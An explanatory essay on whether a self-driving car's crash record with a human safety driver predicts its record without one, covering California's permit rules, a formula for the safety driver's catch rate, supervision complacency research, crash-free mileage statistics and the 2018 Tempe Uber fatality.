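# Does a self-driving car's record with a safety driver predict its record without one?

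## Supervised testing and the assumption behind removing the driver

Companies that build self-driving cars first test them on the road with a trained person in the driver's seat, who watches the car drive and can take over at any moment. Later they remove that person and let the car carry passengers without a driver. To decide when to do this, they need to estimate how the car will drive alone, but nearly all their evidence at that point comes from miles driven with someone there to step in.

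### The system and the person watching it

An automated driving system ("the system" for short) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, includes in that task steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers and signaling. The task doesn't include picking the destination or scheduling the trip. The set conditions, called the system's operating domain, are the roads, speeds, hours and weather for which the developer designed it.

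California's rules use a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 1 and 2, a human still does part of the driving and supervises the rest, so those features are driver assistance, not automated driving systems. A Level 3 system drives, but a person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over when the system signals. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must also handle its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a stable stop. Only Level 4 and 5 systems qualify for testing with an empty driver's seat.

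A safety driver is the trained person who sits in the driver's seat during testing, watches the road and the system, and can take control immediately, which is called a takeover. A disengagement is any switch out of automated mode, whether the driver or the system makes it, so a takeover is one kind of disengagement. California requires safety drivers to have held a valid license for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time, and to have gone ten years without a conviction for driving drunk or drugged. Their employer must train them in defensive driving, including recovery from hazardous situations. Supervised test miles therefore depend on a better-than-average human driver as well as a computer.

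A safety driver's work has little in common with ordinary driving. Safety drivers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, do not navigate, plan paths or steer while the system is on; they monitor and prepare to act if a conflict develops (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). The job is closer to that of a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay on the blog Brad Ideas, compares the two and rates the safety driver's job as harder, because it goes on for so long and a good system gives the driver so little to do. Some developers have put a second employee in the car to monitor the software, partly to keep the first one alert.

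SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known to engineers as J3018, covers how to train safety drivers and run road tests. It recommends that novices ride with experienced testers to learn the right reactions, and that managers brief the crew on any software or hardware update that changes how the car drives. It does not cover collecting data on how the car and the driver performed, which fits its purpose, since it treats the safety driver as a protective measure and not as part of a measuring instrument. The two roles conflict, because a safety driver who takes over early is doing the protective job well but also prevents testers from observing what the system would have done next.

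Some companies instead use a safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car, often in the passenger seat, and has more limited means of intervening. Tesla used monitors when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 and later withdrew them. California's rules require a test driver to sit where a person can do all of the driving, so someone who can stop the car but not steer it does not count as a safety driver there. A company that wants to test on California roads with only a passenger-seat monitor would need the permit for driverless testing.

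Driverless operation means that nobody in the car is able or expected to drive, though employees elsewhere may still be involved. In remote assistance, an employee gives the system information or a revised goal, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the employee steers, brakes and accelerates.

### California's route from supervised testing to paid rides

California law puts the usual stages of self-driving car development in sequence, and the DMV issues a separate permit for each. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes the stages as testing under the constant supervision of a safety driver in the car, testing without a safety driver but with remote supervision, and commercial operation.

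Before a car first drives on public roads, the company must test it under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that it is safe for public roads. The supervised testing permit then lets the car drive there with a safety driver.

To apply for the driverless testing permit, the maker of an ordinary passenger car must have driven at least 50,000 automated miles under the supervised permit, or 500,000 for a heavy truck. Those miles must be spread throughout the operating domain where the company wants to test without a driver. The company reports its mileage to the DMV, along with the past year's crashes, hard-braking events and failures that stopped the system from driving reliably. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. At this step the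 DMV accepts supervised miles in place of driverless ones, and the mileage requirement doesn't include a maximum crash rate.

A deployment permit allows operation outside a testing program. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company seeking one for cars with an empty driver's seat to drive another 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit. Its application must also include what the DMV calls immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane, cannot go on, and needs a human to drive or retrieve it. The supervised record cannot contain these events, because a safety driver would end the same failure by driving away.

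The California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains that companies may carry passengers in test cars under pilot programs, with or without a driver, but may not charge them. To charge fares, a company needs a deployment permit from the Commission, and it must first hold one from the DMV. The 2026 rewrite of the DMV rules did not change these requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

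Nuro, Lucid and Uber are partway through this process with a robotaxi that combines Nuro's self-driving system, Lucid's car and Uber's ride-hailing app. The companies began testing with a driver in December 2025, obtained the driverless testing permit in May 2026 and started driverless tests that November, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026). They plan to open the service to the public in early 2027.

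Most companies with California permits do not have permission to run cars without a safety driver. California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies that could test with a safety driver in late October 2026. In early November, six could test without one and four could deploy, though a deployment permit can also cover a system that still needs a person in the driver's seat. Tesla appears only on the list for testing with a driver. In Texas, however, it began offering driverless rides in San Antonio on November 9, and its registered fleet in the state grew from 42 vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Whether a company's cars run with a safety driver therefore depends on the state as well as the technology.

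### What the assumption claims

Take a system in one operating domain and count its crashes per million miles with a safety driver aboard. The assumption is that this rate, or something a company can compute from the same miles, forecasts the crashes per million miles that the system will have in the same domain with the driver gone. People tend to run together three claims of very different strength:

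- The equal-rate claim: the supervised crash rate is the driverless crash rate.
- The ranking claim: the two rates may differ, but the system with the better supervised record will also be the better one alone.
- The corrected-forecast claim: the raw record misleads, but a company can adjust it for what the safety driver did and so forecast the driverless rate within a useful margin.

Anyone who cites a long run of supervised miles with few crashes as proof that a car is ready is making the equal-rate claim, often without noticing. They are assuming that the car would crash at the same rate without a safety driver. But safety drivers are there to prevent crashes, and if they do, the supervised rate is lower than the rate the system would have had by itself on those miles. The two rates could still match if safety drivers prevented almost nothing, or if some other difference between the modes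 cancelled their effect, but neither is a safe assumption. Waymo's own researchers do not make the equal-rate claim. Schwall and colleagues write that the outcome of an event with an operator aboard "may not reflect the outcome" that the same car would have had without one.

The ranking claim asks for less and sounds safer. It would be enough for a regulator who only wants to know which of two applicants to worry about, or for a company comparing this year's software with last year's. It holds if safety drivers prevent about the same share of crashes everywhere. That share is the catch rate, and nothing forces it to be equal. Suppose one company's system would crash ten times per million miles alone, and its safety drivers prevent 95 percent of those crashes. Another company's system would crash five times, and its drivers prevent 80 percent. The supervised records then show 0.5 and 1 crash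 per million miles. The system that is twice as safe alone looks twice as dangerous. (The formula behind this arithmetic belongs with the question of what a supervised crash rate measures.)

The corrected-forecast claim is the serious one, and also the hardest to check. It requires either an estimate of the catch rate or a reconstruction of each takeover to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. In 2020, Waymo's researchers reconstructed takeovers using counterfactual simulation, which reruns the moments after a takeover on a computer with the system still in charge. They counted every resulting contact event, meaning any touch between the car and another road user or object, however slight. This correction can be no more accurate than the simulation, and it accounts only for the safety driver's takeovers. If removing the driver changes anything else, such as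 what happens when a car gets stuck, the forecast has to account for that separately.

All of these claims also assume that the system that goes driverless is the one that built up the record, but often it is somewhat different. Kothari (2026) reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the more than 100 Lucid cars in the driverless tests have upgraded hardware and software compared with those in the supervised phase. Schwall and colleagues simulated each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time, because newer software had already benefited from those events, and they accept that the results mainly describe the system of 2019. Upgrades presumably make a system better on the whole, but they also mean that the supervised record, strictly speaking, describes an earlier system.

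### Deciding before the driverless miles exist

A company with enough driverless miles could measure its cars' record without a safety driver directly, and wouldn't have to assume that their supervised record predicts it. But the company can collect those miles only by running driverless cars, and it needs evidence to justify doing that in the first place.

Serious crashes are also so rare that the 50,000 miles California requires are almost useless for measuring the injury-crash rate, with or without a safety driver. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives a rule of thumb of roughly one injury crash per 2 million miles for human drivers, which is good enough to show the scale. At that rate, a system exactly as safe as a human would average 0.025 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. A system ten times worse would average 0.25, and if crashes occur independently at a constant rate, it would have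 about a 78 percent chance of finishing without one. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system is no worse than the human figure, a company would need around 6 million miles without an injury crash. Fifty thousand miles can still expose a system that fails often, and the failure and hard-braking reports provide information that the crash count does not.

Schwall and colleagues report that Waymo drove 6.1 million supervised miles in the Phoenix area in 2019, but only 65,000 driverless miles there from the start of 2019 to September 2020, a ratio of about 94 to one. The driverless miles included one collision. At 95 percent confidence, that record alone is compatible with anything from about one collision every 12,000 miles to one every 2.6 million, so any useful forecast had to rely on the supervised miles.

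Waymo now has far more driverless experience, but the problem returns each time the operating domain grows. California requires another 25,000 supervised miles before a passenger-car company can make certain changes to the terms of its driverless testing permit. Outside California, Waymo largely decides for itself. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By early September it was opening driverless rides to the public in three of them, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo can surely learn something about Denver from its driverless miles in Phoenix, but the first evidence about Denver's own streets and weather comes from cars with somebody at the wheel.

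Regulators can also reverse the decision to remove the driver. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways over repeated incursions into active construction zones, including one by three cars on the same day. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the recent encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. If a car approached a construction zone the same way with a specialist aboard, the specialist would probably take over, and the supervised crash count would not change.

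## What a supervised crash rate measures

A supervised crash count reflects the combined performance of the system and the safety driver. Estimating the system's own crash rate requires working out how much the driver affected that count.

### The formula

Let *a* be the number of crashes per million miles that the system would have alone, and *c* the catch rate, so that the safety driver misses a share 1 − *c* of them. Safety drivers also cause some crashes, for instance by braking hard for nothing, so that the car behind runs into them. Call these *d*, again per million miles. Then:

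supervised rate = *a*(1 − *c*) + *d*

With the driver gone, *c* and *d* drop out:

driverless rate = *a* + whatever the removal itself changes

The last term covers effects such as having nobody aboard to move a stuck car. We can treat it as zero for now, because the problem arises even without it.

Suppose two companies test self-driving cars with safety drivers who cause no crashes themselves. The first company's system would crash 10 times per million miles on its own, and its drivers prevent 90 percent of those crashes, leaving 1. The second company's system would crash twice per million miles, and its drivers prevent half of those crashes, also leaving 1. Both companies report 1 crash per million supervised miles, so a regulator who had only those rates could not tell that, without safety drivers, the first fleet would crash five times as often as the second.

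More testing would not have helped, because a hundred million supervised miles would only confirm more precisely that both rates are 1. The formula has three unknowns and testing measures only the supervised rate, so a rate of 1 is consistent with almost any system whose drivers are good enough. When *d* is zero, a rate of 1 means that *a* is 2 if the drivers catch half the crashes, 10 if they catch 90 percent, and 100 if they catch 99 percent.

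Small errors in *c* also matter most when *c* is high. Suppose a company thinks its safety drivers prevent 95 percent of crashes, but the true figure could be anywhere from 93 to 97 percent. If the supervised crash rate is 1, *a* could be anywhere from about 14 to 33. The public should want excellent safety drivers during testing, but such drivers make the system's own crash rate harder to infer.

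### Errors in both directions

Crashes the safety driver prevents make the system look safer than it is by *a* × *c*, while crashes the driver causes make it look more dangerous by *d*. If these amounts happen to be equal, the supervised rate matches the system's own rate. For example, with *a* = 2, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, both rates are 2.

For an immature system, safety drivers almost certainly prevent more crashes than they cause. As the system improves, they have fewer crashes to prevent but may cause as many as before. Suppose a very good system would crash 0.2 times per million miles alone, and its safety drivers prevent half of those crashes but cause 0.5 per million miles of their own. Its supervised rate would be 0.6 crashes per million miles, three times its rate without them.

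Removing the crashes that drivers caused from the crash reports corrects only part of the error, because the crashes that drivers prevented are still missing. A company that does this ends up with *a*(1 − *c*), which is below *a* whenever the drivers prevent any crashes. A smaller problem is that some crashes are hard to classify. If a driver swerves away from a cyclist and hits a parked car, the driver has prevented one crash and caused another, and only the second appears in the reports.

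### Measuring the catch rate

To work out *a*, testers need to know how often the system needed rescuing and how often the rescue worked. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, suggests collecting reliable counts of the demands on a car's safety monitors and of how they responded. He means mainly automatic subsystems that check the main software, but the same counts would work for a human safety driver. Suppose that over 2 million miles the system gets into 20 situations that would end in a crash without help, and the driver rescues it from 18 of them. Then *c* is 0.9 and *a* is 10 per million miles. The crash log records only the two failures. For each of the 18 rescues, somebody has to judge whether a crash would have followed without the driver, and Waymo's researchers used counterfactual simulation to do this.

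Another approach is to measure how often safety drivers fail to take over in time, either on the road or in a driving simulator. Brad Ideas proposes this and suggests that they might fail in one incident in 100, 1,000 or 100,000. These are possibilities, not measurements. If the supervised rate were 1 crash per million miles, they would imply that the system alone would have 100, 1,000 or 100,000 crashes per million miles.

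Companies can also monitor the driver's attention. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) presents a system that combines sensor data from the driver and the vehicle into an attention score. Such a score is useful for warning a driver who has stopped paying attention, but it doesn't measure how often drivers catch the car's mistakes, because an attentive driver can still brake too late or steer the wrong way.

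Even a well-measured catch rate may soon stop being valid, because it depends on the system as much as on the driver. In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied this problem in general, for programs in which one part does the work and another detects its errors and recovers from them. They found that the gain from this arrangement is hard to assess. The main reason, which Strigini explains in his 2021 talk, is that how much safety a monitor adds depends on which hazardous situations the main system produces.

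In a hypothetical case, a system would have 10 crashes per million miles without a safety driver. Nine would come from slow mistakes, such as drifting toward a parked car, and safety drivers would prevent 95 percent of these crashes. The tenth would come from a sudden swerve, a type of crash they would prevent only 20 percent of the time. Overall, they would prevent 87.5 percent of crashes, leaving a supervised rate of 1.25 per million miles.

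Engineers then fix eight of the nine slow mistakes. The system's own rate falls from 10 to 2 crashes per million miles, but the supervised rate falls only from 1.25 to 0.85, because the swerve causes most of the crashes that remain under supervision. The drivers are as alert as before, but their catch rate has dropped from 87.5 to 57.5 percent. If the company uses the old catch rate to estimate the system's own rate, it gets 6.8, more than three times the true rate. If the engineers had fixed the swerve instead, the system's own rate would be 9 and the supervised rate 0.45. The old catch rate would then give an estimate of 3.6, less than half the true rate.

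Brad Ideas argues that the car's errors and the driver's should be "reasonably independent", which would let a company multiply one rate by the other. It also offers some reason for optimism, since drivers may be most careful in the complicated places where the car is most likely to fail. That is plausible at busy junctions, but it doesn't apply to the swerve on an empty road, and the essay acknowledges that drivers get more complacent as the car gets better.

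### Koopman and Osyk's model of supervision

That concession is the center of a model by Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked what a company would have to show before anyone should accept that its supervised testing is safe, and arrived at three conditions:

1. The safety driver is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
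2. The driver handles the failure adequately.
3. The system's failures are of a kind, and come at a frequency, that a human can supervise effectively.

The last condition is unusual because it applies to the system, not the driver. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee that the system meets it. A car that fails once a month without warning may be harder to supervise than one that fails every ten minutes.

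Koopman and Osyk treat the driver and the test car as one system. The failure rate that an outsider observes includes the automated system's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the driver fails to deal with those failures, or *a*(1 − *c*) in the notation above. Every improvement to the automated system would make testing safer if the driver's miss rate stayed fixed, but they argue that it tends to rise as failures become rarer.

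Koopman and Osyk divide the development of a self-driving system into five regions, based on how often the system fails. In the first, it fails so often that testing should stop, and they assume nobody would take such a car onto public roads. In the second, it fails moderately often. The driver expects trouble within seconds or minutes and stays alert, so the main risks are a badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue. In the third, failures are infrequent, and the driver may lose focus and respond late or wrongly. Koopman and Osyk call this region the "valley of degraded supervision" and consider it the most dangerous place to test. In the fourth, failures are very rare and the system detects most of them itself, so even a fairly disengaged driver may respond adequately if given enough warning. In the fifth, the system is believed to almost never fail, and the driver is there in case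 that belief is wrong.

The table below gives invented figures for one imaginary system in each of the last four regions, assuming that the safety drivers cause no crashes. For scale, human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million, according to Brad Ideas.

| Failures are | Crashes per million miles alone (*a*) | Share the driver misses (1 − *c*) | Supervised crashes per million miles |
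|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Infrequent | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Very infrequent | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Almost absent | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The system becomes ten times safer from the top row to the second, but its supervised crash rate becomes eight times worse. A manager who looked only at the crash count would conclude that the new software was much worse. The systems in the top and bottom rows have the same supervised crash rate, a quarter of the human rate, but one would crash a thousand times as often as the other without a safety driver.

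As the system improves, the supervised crash rate rises only if the driver's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the system's own crash rate, *a*, shrinks. If engineers halve *a*, the driver has to miss more than twice as large a share of the would-be crashes for the supervised rate to rise. The driver can't miss more than all of them, so the supervised rate never exceeds *a*, apart from crashes that the driver causes. A dangerous rise therefore requires a driver who is very good at first and a system that would still crash often on its own. Once the system is safe enough alone, a driver's inattention can't do much harm.

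Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical and don't come from a test fleet's data. One curve assumes that people supervise comparatively well, and the other assumes that they do so less well. The second includes a stretch, the valley, where the test car is more dangerous than a conventional car with a human driver. A company therefore can't use the model to determine whether its own drivers have such a valley, how deep it is, or whether the company is in it.

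The direction of the effect has better support than its size. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a newsletter article on driver-assistance features, notes that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to stay attentive during boring tasks. In his thought experiment, a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and hardly any supervisor is ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. He also expects supervisors to learn which functions are unreliable and watch those, while relaxing about the ones that seem to work. If he is right, drivers will be worst at catching unexpected failures, which are the ones a company most needs to learn about before it removes the driver. However, he is writing about ordinary car owners, and a trained employee may well do better.

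Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reach a similar view in their statistical paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They expect that better driving software will most likely make safety drivers less able to step in when needed, because the drivers lose track of the situation, or because they trust the car and doubt they are needed. Like Koopman and Osyk, they give reasons for this relationship but do not measure it.

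Koopman and Osyk advise that companies should not relax supervision as the system matures, and should probably tighten it while the system moves from immature to moderately mature. This is sound advice for protecting the public, but a company that follows it keeps changing *c* on purpose, through more training or a second employee in the car. A falling supervised crash rate could therefore reflect better supervision, a better system, or both.

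The supervised crash rate is the right one for deciding whether a test program endangers other road users, which is what Koopman and Osyk were asking. Brad Ideas uses it the same way, and argues that once the car and safety driver together match an ordinary human driver, a test car puts the public at no more risk than a pizza delivery does. Because the rate measures the car and safety driver together, it is a mistake to apply it to the car alone.

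### A record with no crashes

Even if a company reports no crashes, its true crash rate may be above zero. Statisticians estimate how high such a rate could be with the rule of three: if an event never happens in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

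If *p* is the chance of a crash in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is approximately e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *pn* = 2.996, or about 3. For 500,000 crash-free miles, California's minimum for heavy trucks, the upper bound on *p* is 3/500,000, or 6 crashes per million miles.

Zhao and colleagues explain what this kind of confidence means. If the true rate were above 6 per million, the chance of seeing no crash in that distance would be at most 5 percent. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 6 per million. To calculate that probability, one has to start with a belief about the rate and update it using the crash-free miles driven.

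Half a million miles without a crash still allow a crash rate as high as 6 per million miles, three times the rough human figure of 2 per million. If a safety driver was aboard, that bound applies to the driver and the system together. Dividing it by the share of impending crashes the driver fails to prevent gives a bound on the system alone. That bound is 12 per million if the driver prevents 50 percent of them, and 60 per million, thirty times the human figure, if the driver prevents 90 percent.

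By the same division, ten supervised miles at a catch rate of 90 percent provide as much evidence about the system's crash rate as one unsupervised mile. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system crashes no more than twice per million miles, a company would need 1.5 million crash-free miles without a safety driver, or 15 million with one. The 15 million figure assumes that the company knows the catch rate. If it knew only that the rate was between 90 and 98 percent, it would have to assume 98 percent and drive 75 million supervised miles without a crash.

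Measuring the rate of rarer events takes far more miles. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Strigini equates this to 100 cars driving around the clock for twelve and a half years. The estimate doesn't account for a safety driver's effect on the record.

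A clean record also depends on what the company counts and how carefully it looks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that whenever researchers report zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. Over the same distance, a record of zero contact events of any kind is much stronger than one of zero police-reported crashes.

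The rule also assumes that every mile carries the same chance of a crash, independent of the others. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that some failures are neither random nor independent, and that driving many miles is likely to miss the unusual cases that matter most for safety. If a software fault makes a car misread a certain kind of trailer, the car will probably misread nearly every one it meets. Half a million miles on streets without such trailers would not reveal the fault. Zhao and colleagues accept the assumption as a workable approximation in many cases, but only for a finished system in unchanging conditions, which hardly describes a test program.

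Their own method for handling change shows how hard it is to account for removing the driver. They consider an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that a system's fatality rate is a hundred times lower than a human's, and they always draw the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief. This assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles, rather than 275 million, to be 95 percent confident that the system is at least as safe as a human driver. If the developer then updates the system and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch.

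If we treat removing the safety driver as the update, the assessor would have to state how confident they are that the car is at least as safe without the driver as with one. That confidence should be low for any system the driver still sometimes has to rescue, because the driver was there to make the car safer. In Zhao and colleagues' example, if that confidence is 10 percent or less, their method guarantees no confidence in the updated system, however long the old record is.

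## When safety drivers take over, and when they do not

The catch rate is an average over many moments in which a safety driver either took control in time or didn't. Each moment lasts a few seconds, and the driver has to get several things right in that time. Mistakes at different points distort the test record in different directions, and some are never recorded.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a test car is traveling at 30 mph toward a delivery truck stopped in its lane. The safety driver has to notice the truck, judge whether the system will deal with it, decide whether to step in, and then brake or steer. After taking over, the driver also has to handle the car's new position, which might be safely behind the truck or halfway into the next lane with another car approaching fast.

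Judging whether the system will brake is the hard part, because a system that is about to brake looks just like one that isn't until the braking starts. If the system normally slows at a gentle 10 feet per second squared, it will start braking about 97 feet from the truck. A safety driver who needs 0.8 seconds to respond, and then brakes hard at 23 feet per second squared, must decide no later than about 77 feet from it. That leaves the driver 20 feet, or less than half a second, to see whether the car is slowing.

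A driver who doesn't wait that half second will often take over from a system that was about to stop by itself, but one who waits slightly longer may hit the truck. The possible errors are recorded as follows.

| Error | What happened | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeover | The system would have coped | A takeover |
| Missed takeover, system copes | The driver was not ready, but did not have to be | None |
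| Missed takeover, system fails | Nobody stopped the car | A crash |
| Late takeover | The driver acted too late to avoid contact | A takeover and a crash, perhaps a milder one |
| Harmful takeover | The driver's own maneuver caused the crash | A takeover and a crash that the system might have avoided |

A real rescue also enters the record as a takeover without a crash, exactly like a needless one.

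### A missed takeover in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one safety driver inside.

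The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

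The system then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and relied on the safety driver to act if the danger was real. But the system gave her no warning during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented this crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the woman, and from then on she was where a driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. But the safety driver had looked down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show, about six seconds before impact, and she didn't look up until one second before it.

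The in-car video showed that she had supervised the whole trip this way. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. Nothing went wrong on that lap, so the lapse would not have appeared in any crash or takeover count. We know about it only because investigators reviewed the video after someone died. Uber would otherwise have counted that third of a mile as supervised, although the car effectively had no safety driver.

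It is hard to say how many other miles were like that. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. But its managers seldom checked the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The company employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone. The driver in the crash had a clean disciplinary record and a recent performance award, and she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, so managers could not have identified her as a risk from her file.

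The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in vigilance that Koopman and Osyk assume in their curve. The investigators found no evidence of fatigue. At the time, Uber let its safety drivers work 4.5 hours before a compulsory break and up to ten hours in total. It later cut this to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Shorter shifts presumably help with tiredness, but this driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a paper on how people assign responsibility for such crashes, notes that vigilance can fail even over short periods of supervision.

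The last-moment turn of the wheel also makes the crash hard to classify. Steering switches the system off, so the system technically disengaged 0.02 seconds before the crash. An analyst who sorted crashes by who was in control at impact would count this one as manual driving. To avoid that, the analyst also has to look at the seconds before the crash.

### Drivers who watched the hazard and still hit it

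Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that distraction is only part of the reason drivers fail to take over, so a camera pointed at the driver would not fully solve the problem. The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the automated car's path.

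Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility didn't prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. After half an hour of faultless driving, they expected the car to handle it.

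With 76 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval around that figure runs from roughly 19 to 39 percent. I would not use the figure in the formula for the supervised crash rate, because it describes one surprise, staged on a test track after a long run without failures. Safety drivers get training that these participants didn't, and they have usually seen their system fail before, which should make them quicker to suspect it. But a safety driver on a mature system may go weeks without seeing a dangerous failure, compared with half an hour in the experiment. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters more, but it does show that a driver can pass every test of visual attention and still fail to take over when needed.

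People supervising a car more often respond late than miss the takeover altogether. In a driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants met hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Most of them acted early when driving manually. When they supervised a driver-assistance system with their hands off the wheel, they began their first relevant maneuver significantly later and closer to a collision. These participants were not professional safety drivers either, but anyone who first waits to see what the car will do would probably respond later.

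Uber required its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, which shortens the time between deciding to take over and doing so. After the crash, the company installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, which helps drivers notice hazards. Neither measure does much for a driver who is watching the hazard with hands ready but believes the car is about to brake.

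### What the reaction times leave out

Early reports from California seem more encouraging about professional safety drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analyzed the reports that companies filed with the DMV for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google, whose project later became Waymo, and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times, and both averaged about 0.83 seconds. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second". *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) puts the average across several such studies at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, faster than the 1.13 seconds it gives for ordinary drivers braking a car.

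But the comparison is biased in favor of safety drivers, because California defined reaction time as the time from when the system alerted the driver to a failure to when the driver took control. By then the system had already detected the problem and determined that it couldn't handle it, so the driver only had to act. The figures exclude cases in which a safety driver took over unprompted, because there was no alert to measure from.

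Unprompted takeovers matter most for predicting how the system will do alone. A system that detects its own failure can at least try to stop safely, but one that doesn't detect it will keep going. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The average reaction time is about four times that long, so an average driver would have responded to the alert only after the car hit the woman.

The average also hides slower responses. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the system alerted the same safety driver that it was switching off, and she took three seconds to take control. The delay may have been harmless, since Uber's system gave early warning of some disengagements, such as when the car was about to leave its mapped area. But at 45 mph, a car travels about 200 feet in three seconds, compared with 55 feet in 0.83 seconds.

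Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as each company accumulated miles, which they attributed to growing trust in the system. The correlations were statistically significant but tiny, 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so accumulated mileage accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times. The rise is consistent with the complacency research, but other things also changed as the miles accumulated, including the software and the kinds of failure that remained, so I would treat it only as a hint.

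### Takeovers the system did not need

Safety drivers also err in the other direction. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) recorded every takeover in a Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a fixed suburban route, totaling 236 km, with a safety driver at the wheel and another person who could intervene remotely. People took over 30 times, or about once every 8 km. The researchers left out disengagements by the system because it could not detect when it was beyond its limits.

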